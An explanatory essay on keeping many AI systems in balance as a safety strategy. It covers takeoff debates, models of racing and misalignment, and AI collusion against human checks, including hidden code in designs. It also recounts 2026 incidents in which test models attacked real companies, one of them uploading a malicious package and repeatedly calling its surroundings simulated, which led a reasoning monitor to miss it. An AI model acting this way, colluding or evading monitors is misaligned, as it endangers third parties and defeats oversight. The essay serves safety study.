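# Keeping Many AI Systems in Balance as a Safety Strategy

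## What does it mean to keep AI plural on purpose, and where did the idea come from?

Keeping AI plural is a strategy for avoiding an AI catastrophe. Its supporters want several independently controlled AI systems, close enough in capability that none can override the rest. If one system acted against people, or its owners used it to seize power, the others could resist. Competition between companies and countries already produces some plurality without anyone planning it. The strategy is to preserve that plurality deliberately, through decisions about what developers publish, how dominant they may become, what kinds of AI they build and which technologies get funding. The main alternatives are a single supervised project or an international cap on all developers. Supporters of these approaches think they are safer than having many competing systems.

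### The basic terms

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. In the Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Scott Alexander illustrated the problem with Google Maps, which still occasionally told people to drive off a cliff after years of polishing. Google could patch that error, but an AI more capable than its makers might prevent them from changing its goals, because the change would make its current goals less likely to be achieved.

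A unipolar world has one dominant power, and a multipolar world has several that must take each other into account. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the word singleton for a single top-level decision-making body with no effective rival. The term covers more than tyrants and machines. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson (Hanson and Yudkowsky), included as possible singletons a federated world government with its own military and a "galactic operating system" whose master account is controlled by an 80% majority vote.

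One way to become a singleton is to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world against all opposition. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems make very rapid progress by doing the research that improves AI systems, might produce such a lead. Yudkowsky traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good. If each improvement speeds up the next, a head start of a few months could grow into a gap that no rival can close.

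Training an AI model produces a very long list of numbers, called its weights or parameters, and anyone with the list and enough computers can run the model. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the list private and sells access to the model.

### Four things that can be plural

People who say they want "many AIs" may mean many developers, the organizations that train the systems. They may mean many trained models, each with its own weights. They may mean many running copies, since one model can run on thousands of machines at once. Or they may mean many controllers, the people who can direct a system, alter it or switch it off.

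Suppose one developer trains a model and rents a thousand copies to a thousand firms. All the copies have the same weights, though they look like separate systems because they do different work for different managers and some compete for the same customers. If training gave the model a hidden goal, every copy has that goal, and a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the rest. The firms also have less control than they appear to, because the developer can change the model overnight or cut a customer off.

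| Arrangement | Developers | Trained models | Running copies | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer rents its model to a thousand firms | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | The developer |
| The developer publishes the weights and a thousand firms run them | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | Each firm, over its own copy |
| Three developers work under one government's orders | 3 | 3 | Many | The government |
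| Three developers compete, each with its own model | 3 | 3 | Many | Each developer, over its own model |

Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's control over the firms that use it but does not fix a flaw in the model. If a government takes command of three competing laboratories, their models remain as different as before, but the government controls all of them. A high count on any of these measures is also not enough if capability is very uneven, because a thousand weak systems may be unable to check one very strong one.

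### Three dangers

Plurality is meant to reduce the risk of takeover by one misaligned AI. The hope is that other AI systems, with different goals and comparable abilities, would notice the attempt and have reasons to oppose it. This depends on the number of different trained models, because copies of the misaligned one are more likely to help it.

Keeping AI plural is also meant to prevent the people who control one AI from seizing power. Alignment does not protect against this and may make it worse, since a would-be dictator needs a perfectly obedient system. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. If AI systems do that work, the remaining obstacle is other people with their own AI systems, so the protection depends on how many separate controllers there are.

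The last danger is what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which one flaw or event makes several supposedly independent systems fail together. It requires no ambition on anyone's part. If hospitals, banks and power grids all run on one model, a single mistake in it affects all of them at once. Different models might at least fail at different times, leaving people something to fall back on.

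A measure that reduces one danger can worsen another. A very good free model would give many more people access to AI, but it might also leave half the economy dependent on the same weights. It therefore helps to ask which count a proposal raises and which danger that count affects.

### Markets inside computers

The earliest of the idea's main texts, *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988), was written to improve the coordination of large software systems, not to keep AI plural. It proposed that programs trade with one another. The owners of computers would charge programs for storage and processor time. Programs would pass the cost on to the programs or people they served, perhaps adding a royalty, and the final user would pay the bill. Prices would give each program more information about demand in the rest of the system than any central scheduler could have. This applies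 Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning to software.

Two of Miller and Drexler's ideas carried over to later arguments about AI. First, they held that human society as a whole is arguably the most intelligent system known, although it typically has no goals of its own. On this view, intelligence can be "separated from the ideas of individuality, consciousness, and will", and a highly capable system need not be a single agent with goals. Second, they worked out how programs that distrust each other can cooperate. No program may read or tamper with another's contents, and reputations follow programs from one deal to the next. Computers can prevent violations of such rules, whereas human law can only punish them afterwards. In a companion paper, *Comparative Ecology* (1988), Miller and Drexler saw markets as a way to evolve software more competent than anything people could design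 directly.

The scheme assumes a set of basic rules that no participant can break. That was a reasonable assumption for the simple programs of 1988. It is much harder to say whether such rules would hold against an AI more capable than the people who built it, and Miller and Drexler did not address that question.

### Would one AI run away from the rest?

Hanson and Yudkowsky took up that harder question in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, where they disagreed about takeoff, the passage from weak AI to AI far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff, in which one system improves itself until it can overpower everyone, while Hanson expected a whole economy of AI developers to grow together. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander later summarized Hanson's view as a gradual takeoff like the Industrial Revolution, in which gears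 led to steam engines and steam engines to railroads.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, meaning a few deep insights into how to learn and reason. He expected that a project that found those insights first would depend little on others, and that it could not easily trade knowledge with rivals because differently built AIs would represent knowledge differently. Hanson thought it was mostly content, meaning useful detail that accumulates slowly. He argued that developers who adopt common standards can share content, and that those who start from scratch on their own rarely beat them.

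Hanson quantified this doubt. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective. But to take over the world, an AI would have to match something like ten billion humans, which would take about 33 doublings if it started at human level and more if it started below. He saw no sign in AI research of so many large insights coming in quick succession.

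Neither Hanson's nor Yudkowsky's picture of how AI would be built has held up especially well. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture, but that is fairly close to how developers now build their systems. Yet those systems also depend on vast amounts of human writing and computing power, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content better than Yudkowsky's on insight.

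The most useful part of the exchange for plurality as a policy is a distinction Yudkowsky drew almost in passing between three ways technology might advance. If progress is smooth, nobody pulls far ahead even if every developer keeps its discoveries secret. If progress is steeper, a developer that keeps its discoveries private compounds its lead until it dominates, but if developers share, the leader controls only a small fraction of progress. If progress comes in sudden jumps, one further discovery can give its finder the option of taking over the world, no matter how much everyone had shared before. Deliberate plurality is therefore useful only in the second case, because sharing is unnecessary in the first and futile in the third. Yudkowsky placed AI in the third.

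Yudkowsky also raised an objection that does not depend on takeoff being local. Even if no AI outruns the others, together they may outrun humanity, and writing the slow and defenseless humans out of the system would then be "a trivial coordination problem" for them. Hanson answered that AIs would need property rights and courts to keep peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would threaten those institutions. He also wanted developers to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for any plausible harm done by their AIs, much as the owner of a pit bull should. His answer about institutions seems strong if they protect everyone under one set of rules, but weaker if AIs can distinguish humans from AIs and agree to exclude humans from those protections, as people have often done to other people.

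Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about values. Yudkowsky thought the world without a singleton was the "obviously abhorrent" one, where rival powers waste the universe's resources on defense and nobody can stop atrocities inside a neighbor's territory. In the comments under *Singletons Rule OK*, Hanson allowed that people might want a singleton if they could choose its kind, but he was wary of the total war that creating one might require. One reader preferred "contending powers and lots of incidental casualties" to any singleton, arguing that a tyrant would sooner or later inherit its complete control and leave little hope of recovering freedom.

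Bostrom drew much of this together in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and tied the outcome to the speed of AI takeoff. A takeoff lasting hours, days or weeks would probably give one project a decisive strategic advantage, while one lasting years or decades would leave room for several projects. He warned that even in this multipolar case, cheap digital workers could drive human wages below subsistence, and one power might still come to dominate the others later.

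### OpenAI's founding and Alexander's reply

OpenAI adopted the idea in December 2015, when it introduced itself as a non-profit with $1 billion in commitments. Its announcement, as it now appears on its website, says AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). The copy that Conn (2015) posted that day in *OpenAI Announced* instead has "as is possible safely", as does the quotation the next day in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), so the website version lacks the contested word "safely".

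The co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, explained their thinking in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Alexander quoted at length. Musk thought that many AIs were probably better than a few. Levy asked whether open technology would empower Dr. Evil. Altman replied that humans can restrain bad actors because most people are good, and that many AIs would restrain the occasional bad one in the same way. He feared a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, which might go wrong or fall into Dr. Evil's hands with "nothing to counteract it". His answer covers both takeover by an AI and seizure of power by a person, and proposes many AIs as the remedy. It assumes, however, that owners can control their AIs and that stopping an attack is not much harder than launching one.

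Alexander challenged the assumption that whoever builds an AI can control it. He imagined people in 1920 who fear that one country will monopolize the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that anyone can build from car parts and mail the instructions to every household. If someone builds the bomb slightly wrong, it destroys a hemisphere. For AI, he argued, the person to worry about is Dr. Amoral, who means no harm but skips the safety work to finish first. Dr. Good tests for years and so loses any fair race. Dr. Good's one advantage would be having the best researchers and keeping their results secret. Publishing those results removes that advantage, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace.

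The argument relies on a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from the intelligence of a cow to building structures around the sun within a month or so. Alexander's case for this was mostly evolutionary. On a scale of how much evolutionary work each mind took, he put cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99, *Homo erectus* at 99.9 and modern humans at 100, so nearly all the differences that matter in practice fall at the very top of the scale. After such a jump, it would hardly matter who had copies of the AI, because soon nobody would control them.

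But if takeoff is slow, he thought openness would help little. He pointed out that rivals overtook Microsoft even though it once looked unstoppable, and argued that a government would act against anyone who became even a quarter as powerful as itself. This half of the essay is less convincing because it leaves out a takeoff of intermediate speed, where a lead grows too fast for ordinary competition to close but slowly enough for sharing to matter. It also assumes that the government won't be the one seizing power.

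Alexander's argument drew replies from both sides. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) defended open AI as a way to turn public opinion against secret, large-scale projects. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, accepted much of Alexander's conditional argument. In a passage that Willison reproduces, Sutskever wrote that publishing everything helps the unscrupulous if takeoff is hard and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "open" would mean that everyone shares the benefits.

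### *Gaming the Future*

Miller returned to the subject in 2022 with Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann in *Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with emerging technologies. The book made the connection to AI takeover explicit. The three writers hoped that a variety of AIs could reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. These AIs would operate within institutions, such as property rights and secure digital commerce, that future agents would rather join than replace. The writers wanted to prevent any unipolar takeover "at all costs", even a well-meant one, because powerful positions attract people who want power.

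*Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, argues that checks and balances among AIs might not protect humans. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) According to the post, constitutional checks work because politicians have limited ability to collude. AIs might collude more easily by exchanging ideas directly in the form their networks use, inspecting each other's code, and settling on a shared set of goals. They could observe every check and balance among themselves and still act as a single unchecked government toward humans. Bayesian Investor writes that "Chimpanzees are not helped much by a better balance of power among humans." Similarly, cats have trained people to feed them and pay for their medical care, but they have no say when people coordinate to spay them.

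The same critic did not think this settled the matter. AIs of about human ability would probably not be able to merge their aims so thoroughly, so a balance among them might do some good for a period of unknown length. The critic also thought a world dictator would be less bad than extinction, and so not something to avoid "at all costs".

Four current proposals aim to keep AI plural. Advocates of open weights want developers to publish their trained models, so that no company or government can keep the most capable AI to itself. Advocates of competition policy want antitrust law and public investment to stop one developer from dominating. Drexler's comprehensive AI services would provide general capability through many task-focused systems instead of one agent. The programmer Vitalik Buterin proposes defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people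 without concentrating power. Critics of all four object that a larger number of powerful systems in more hands means more misaligned or reckless actors, any one of which might be enough to cause a catastrophe. They also object that no balance will last, because one side will eventually pull ahead.

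## Do more AI systems mean more checks or more dangers?

More AI systems mean more chances for one of them to go wrong, as critics say. They also make it less likely that most of them go wrong together, which supporters of plurality count on. Which effect matters depends on whether a single bad system is enough to cause a catastrophe.

### How many bad systems does it take?

Suppose each of n AI systems is misaligned with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are misaligned is pⁿ. The chance that none is misaligned is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is misaligned is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With five systems and p = 0.2, the chance is 0.0003 that all five are misaligned, 0.058 that at least three are, and 0.67 that at least one is.

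| Number of systems (p = 0.2) | At least one misaligned | More than half misaligned | All misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.058 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.006 | 0.0000001 |

Going from one system to five makes it more than three times as likely that there is a bad system somewhere, and less than a third as likely that bad systems are in the majority. (Real systems share data and methods, so their flaws probably overlap, and the figures in each row would then lie closer together.)

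Which column applies depends on the catastrophe. If one AI can design a pandemic and release it before anyone reacts, the number of well-behaved AIs elsewhere hardly matters, and the first column applies. If a misaligned AI has to take over armies, power grids and data centers that other AIs help to guard, it probably needs help from most of them. So the same five systems could make a takeover less likely and a pandemic more likely. The risk also depends on how evenly capability is spread, and on whether the well-behaved systems would notice an attack in time and have the authority to respond. Much of this depends on how strong defenses are.

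The reassuring results in the middle column also depend on p being below one half. At p = 0.6, the chance that at least three of five systems are misaligned is 0.68, which is worse than the 0.6 for a single system. Majority voting therefore doesn't help if alignment fails by default, because most of the systems would probably be misaligned.

### When every developer means well

The at-least-one formula also applies to a danger that can arise without misaligned AI or bad people. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members can each take some step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Nobody knows the step's true value V\*, which is negative if the step does more harm than good. Each member forms an estimate equal to V\* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is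 positive.

If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors and V\* is the true value of a harmful step, one member mistakes the step for a good one with probability p = 1 − F(−V\*), and at least one of N members does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If V\* = −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single member makes this mistake about 16% of the time, but at least one member makes it about 50% of the time in a group of four and 58% in a group of five. Everyone in this model wants the common good, and nobody's estimate is biased. The risk still grows with the group because the most optimistic member decides for all, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

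Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done this but hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

Frontier developers are in a similar position whenever each decides alone whether a model is safe enough to release. The problem is milder if the developer can withdraw the model later. It also comes from making decisions separately more than from having separate systems, and developers could stay independent while making a few dangerous decisions together. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following February. In the mathematical model, a majority vote does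 almost as well as knowing the true value. Where a vote is impossible, each member can demand stronger evidence as the group grows. In one example, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best rule is to act only on estimates above 0.54 if two people could act, and above 1 if four could.

These remedies have limits. National laws can restrain the developers in one country, but then the most optimistic country decides whether a risky step is taken. The curse also applies in reverse to precautions that work only when everyone joins in, because any one member can spoil them. A large group will therefore tend to take too many risky steps and too few joint precautions.

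Bostrom and colleagues raise a serious doubt about their own advice. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have outvoted. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Unilateral action may have done good on balance because past societies were too deferential to authority. That defense of unilateral action seems weak for AI companies, which earn money and prestige by releasing models and aren't obviously too cautious.

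### How racing changes the odds

So far p has not depended on the number of systems. Competition could raise p, because a developer that fears losing may skip safety work. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of this in *Racing to the Precipice*.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability and the less a team gains by dropping its precautions.

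A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and that all teams choose the same safety level s. What does one team gain by lowering its safety level by a tiny amount ε?

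- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win is worth the difference, se. The gain is therefore εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The cost is ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety until a further cut would lose them as much as it gains, which happens at s = μ/(en). At that point, called a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. More teams increase the danger because each one is less likely to win if it keeps safety high. It therefore has less to lose by cutting safety, while the benefit of overtaking the others stays the same.

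Armstrong and colleagues then vary what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the largest risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. This makes close races more dangerous.

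Putting μ = 1 into the model's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No information | Each team knows its own capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and ignorance is always the safest case. The safety of ignorance is a problem for plurality, because rivals can check each other better if they know what the others have built, but then they also know how close the race is.

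Adding teams can raise or lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. If capabilities are public, the same change raises it from about 10% to 22%.

A race between developers can also make a catastrophe more likely than it would be with one developer, even if it requires a majority of systems to be misaligned. If competition raised p from 0.2 to 0.4, the chance that at least three of five systems are misaligned would rise from 0.058 to 0.32, compared with 0.2 for a single developer working without hurry.

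Much of this follows from the model's assumptions. It assumes that only finishing first matters, which makes sense if the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, but plurality is supposed to prevent any team from gaining one. If teams lose little by coming second, they have less reason to gamble, so the model describes several teams racing toward a unipolar world better than it describes a lasting balance. It also assumes that safety work only slows a team down, but customers may prefer a reliable AI. It assumes that any team can reach complete safety if it is patient enough, which is optimistic if nobody knows how to align a very capable AI. Finally, the model counts only accidents as failures, so a winner that used a perfectly obedient AI to seize power would count as a success.

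Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the teams cannot make agreements with each other. They suggest relaxing this assumption in practice by building trust, sharing technology or merging teams. Merging addresses the race by centralizing development, but a merger of companies would not stop national projects from racing each other.

### Would the AIs side with each other?

Sound systems can outvote bad ones only if they oppose them. Bad systems with different goals can also check each other, but only while they remain rivals. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejected the idea that bad systems would check each other in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. Point 34 on the list supports Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that AIs could easily agree to leave humans out. It argues that humans could not take part in agreements between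 superintelligences, partly because humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

Point 35 deals with attempts to play AIs off against each other. Suppose people ask one AI to design tiny machines and another to check the designs. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker wants paperclips. The designer can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify this commitment by examining how the designer works, it has a good reason to accept. If it can't, the designer could hide code in its design for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between them. A sufficiently capable checker would recognize this code, but a human would not.

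This goes further than the earlier worry that AIs would collude more easily than politicians, because it explains why neither side would have to trust the other. But Yudkowsky says that human-level intelligences could not verify commitments in this way. Today's AIs would also find such a deal hard to check, because researchers still cannot reliably read a model's goals from its weights, and competing developers usually keep those weights secret. Both AIs in the example are also misaligned. An aligned checker would turn the offer down, and at p = 0.2 it is very unlikely that all five systems would be misaligned, though Yudkowsky thinks p is far higher.

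Milder collusion doesn't require this ability. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026) cites experiments in which pricing agents built on language models, each working for a different seller, arrived on their own at prices above the competitive level in markets with few sellers. Customers paid more as a result.

### Informers and early rebels

However, rival AIs have strong reasons to expose each other. Two AIs that each want the whole universe for a different purpose cannot both succeed. An AI that reports another's plot removes a competitor and wins the trust of the people in charge. Every new AI threatens the existing ones, and so does every upgrade, because the developer may change the next version's goals.

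A misaligned AI in such a world cannot simply wait until it is strong enough to defeat humanity. Its chance of getting what it wants is roughly P/N, where P is its chance of defeating humanity and N is the number of equally matched AIs, itself included, that would then fight over the result. Suppose P doubles every year. If N grows by half each year, waiting a year raises the AI's chance of getting what it wants by a third. But if N triples each year, waiting a year lowers that chance by a third, and the AI does best to attack immediately, however poor its chances. Many of these early rebellions would fail in public, warning people before a stronger AI tried.

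This argument depends on the AIs having goals that leave nothing to share. AIs with more modest aims might each settle for part of the world, and several could pool their strength to raise P for all of them. Such an alliance would be worse for humanity than one AI acting alone. It would also be fragile, since any member could gain by striking first and only other AIs could punish it. Yudkowsky would answer that verified commitments remove the need for punishment. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how well and how soon AIs can verify each other's intentions.

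*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the arrangement to a city of feuding sociopaths that a few children supposedly govern. The children keep a chest of treasure and reward anyone who informs on a plot, which works until the sociopaths are able to take the chest. The comparison is a good reason not to rely on informers indefinitely, though they could still be useful for a while.

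Early warnings also carry a risk, because any attempted rebellion might succeed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds. People would have to learn enough from the first few failures to prevent later attempts.

### Losing control without a rebellion

Competition might also push humans aside even if no AI rebels or plots. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described how this could happen in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In the main story, companies adopt software that does the work of managers, and companies that are slow to automate fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, too fast for banks and regulators to follow, and sell people plenty of cheap goods. Because prices are low, nobody can show in court that the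 companies are doing harm. By the time people understand that the companies no longer serve them, they can't do without the companies. Industry gradually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need but machines don't.

Critch then retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep up. The ending stays the same because the pressure to produce more does not depend on who takes which step. In the bank version, regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules grow faster, and the stricter ones give in or lose importance. Correcting or shutting down one AI or company would not help much, since another would take its place. Critch proposes reducing the competitive pressure as well as aligning the individual systems.

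It is not clear why companies with aligned AIs would lose this contest. They could automate just as fully, compete just as well, and give the profits to their human shareholders. Sharing profits this way would protect people who own shares, but it would not stop companies from using up air and water that nobody owns.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) generalized this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to function. In the United States, labor receives about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. If AI replaces most workers, officials and soldiers, every state could become more like an oil state. People might stay rich but lose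 their influence or, in a worse outcome, become unable to afford land, energy and other necessities because AI systems can use these resources more profitably.

Kulveit and colleagues also considered whether the economy, the state and culture could keep each other in check, which is similar to the hope behind plurality. They doubt it for two main reasons. First, influence works in both directions, so a company can use its money to weaken the government that regulates it, as tobacco companies did for decades. Second, fixing a problem in one area can move it to another. If the state supports everyone who has lost their income to AI, those people come to depend entirely on the state, which no longer needs their taxes. More competing AI systems would not obviously help with either problem, because the systems can balance each other while all of them depend less on humans.

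The argument is weaker on timing and inevitability. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A serious accident or a political backlash might interrupt that progress. Voters can also act while they still have power, for instance by giving everyone shares in AI companies or reserving some decisions for humans.

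A single AI system would remove competition between developers, and whoever controlled it could decide to keep humans in important jobs. But employers, officials and generals could all still replace people with it, and if they did, everyone would depend on one controller. Trivedi and colleagues add that if a single system's alignment is slightly wrong, or conditions change in ways its training did not cover, there is no other system to compare it with or turn to. They acknowledge that decentralization alone guarantees nothing. Competition encourages cooperation when the parties meet repeatedly, can recognize each other and can punish cheating, but AI systems often act anonymously or through intermediaries.

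### The break-ins of 2026

During 2026, models from several developers broke into the computers of real organizations during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts OpenAI's July 21 disclosure that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment, then discusses incidents involving Anthropic's own Claude models. In August, Meta said that its model had exploited a security hole in an outside service, according to Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case, used login details from a public repository in the other two, and stopped when it identified the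 companies as real.

Claude models behaved worse in some cases. Anthropic published a detailed assessment of four incidents in September. The models had been given hacking exercises and told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming that the exercise included it. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite clear evidence that they were not. An internal research model stopped once it realized that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran it from points partway through the run, it usually went on attacking.

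Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a fifth case, which had a different cause. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions online.

These cases are good evidence that models from several leading developers can do serious things that nobody intended, but poor evidence of how often different models fail independently. One outside tester, Irregular, ran the exercises in which Gemini, Claude and other companies' models broke out, and it told Sabin that the same security issues were behind the Gemini case and similar ones at other developers. The number of companies involved therefore partly reflects one mistake in the testing.

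The incidents also do not show AI systems trying to take over. The testers had told the models to hack something and had switched off safeguards included in the public versions of Claude. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed, each run involved one copy of a model working alone. Anthropic found no coordination between copies, no attempt to hide their actions and no goal beyond the exercise. None of the four incidents became a catastrophe, which suggests that a single misbehaving system was not enough to cause a catastrophe in 2026, at least when it was not trying to.

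Results are mixed on whether AI can monitor AI. Anthropic used Claude to search 9.2 million suspicious transcripts for further cases and found that its newest live monitors reliably catch this kind of behavior. But another set of automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. They accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated because the model had repeated it so often.

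## Would different AI systems fail independently?

Adding more AI systems gives little protection against common-cause failures, in which one shared flaw makes several systems fail together. If five systems share a flaw, a sixth or seventh will probably have it too. The safety gained from having many systems therefore depends on how much they have in common.

### What one shared flaw does

If five AI systems each fail with probability 0.2, independently of one another, the chance that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. Now suppose that half of each system's risk comes from a shared flaw. With probability 0.1 the flaw takes effect and all five fail. Otherwise each fails independently with probability 0.111, so each system's total risk is still 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.2. The chance that all five fail is now 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111⁵, or about 0.10. That is about 300 times as high as for independent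 systems, although each system is as reliable as before.

| | At least one fails | More than half fail | All fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Five independent systems | 0.67 | 0.058 | 0.0003 |
| Five systems with a shared flaw | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Ten systems with a shared flaw | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Adding more systems can't bring the chance of total failure below 0.1, but halving the risk from the shared flaw would roughly halve that chance. However, because similar systems tend to fail together, the chance that at least one of five fails is 0.50, compared with 0.67 if they failed independently. If a single bad system is enough to cause a catastrophe, similar systems are somewhat safer than different ones.

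The same arithmetic applies to safety techniques. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), Dung and Mai point out that ten safeguards protect no better than one if they always fail together. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, two US Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, apply a similar mathematical model to companies whose agents all run on the same AI model. They find that part of the risk remains however many agents there are. They conclude that regulators would have to limit dependence on a single AI model in advance, because monitoring cannot remove this part of the risk.

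### Why rival companies build similar systems

Hundreds of leading AI companies might still produce similar AI systems. The companies would probably all use similar training methods and data, so a flaw in the methods could appear in every system. If people relied on those systems to build their defenses, the defenses might be flawed too.

Different developers' systems become alike for several reasons. Their training data overlap because the developers all collect text from the public internet. Most developers also use the same basic method, first training a network to predict text and then rewarding it for answers that people or other AI systems rate highly. If raters tend to favor confident answers over correct ones, every developer that uses such ratings will push its model toward sounding confident. Researchers also take their knowledge with them when they change employers or start companies,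 as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. A shared supplier can be a common weakness too. One outside testing company ran the exercises in which several developers' models broke into real systems.

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, which can pass on more than the text appears to contain. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything but numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it sometimes names the cat.

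A hidden goal could spread this way, but the effect has narrow limits. Cloud and colleagues did not find it when the teacher and student came from different base models, so it is mainly a danger among models that share a base. Nief and colleagues found it fragile even among those models. In the open models they tested, it appeared only when training adjusted a small add-on to the model, and disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also mostly disappeared if the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. Models from rival developers are more likely to pick up each other's flaws through ordinary text in which the flaws are visible.

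### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. One dataset had 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong answers. Models choosing among these at random would agree a third of the time, but pairs agreed 60% of the time on average. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten answers per question, pairs agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even across different developers and architectures.

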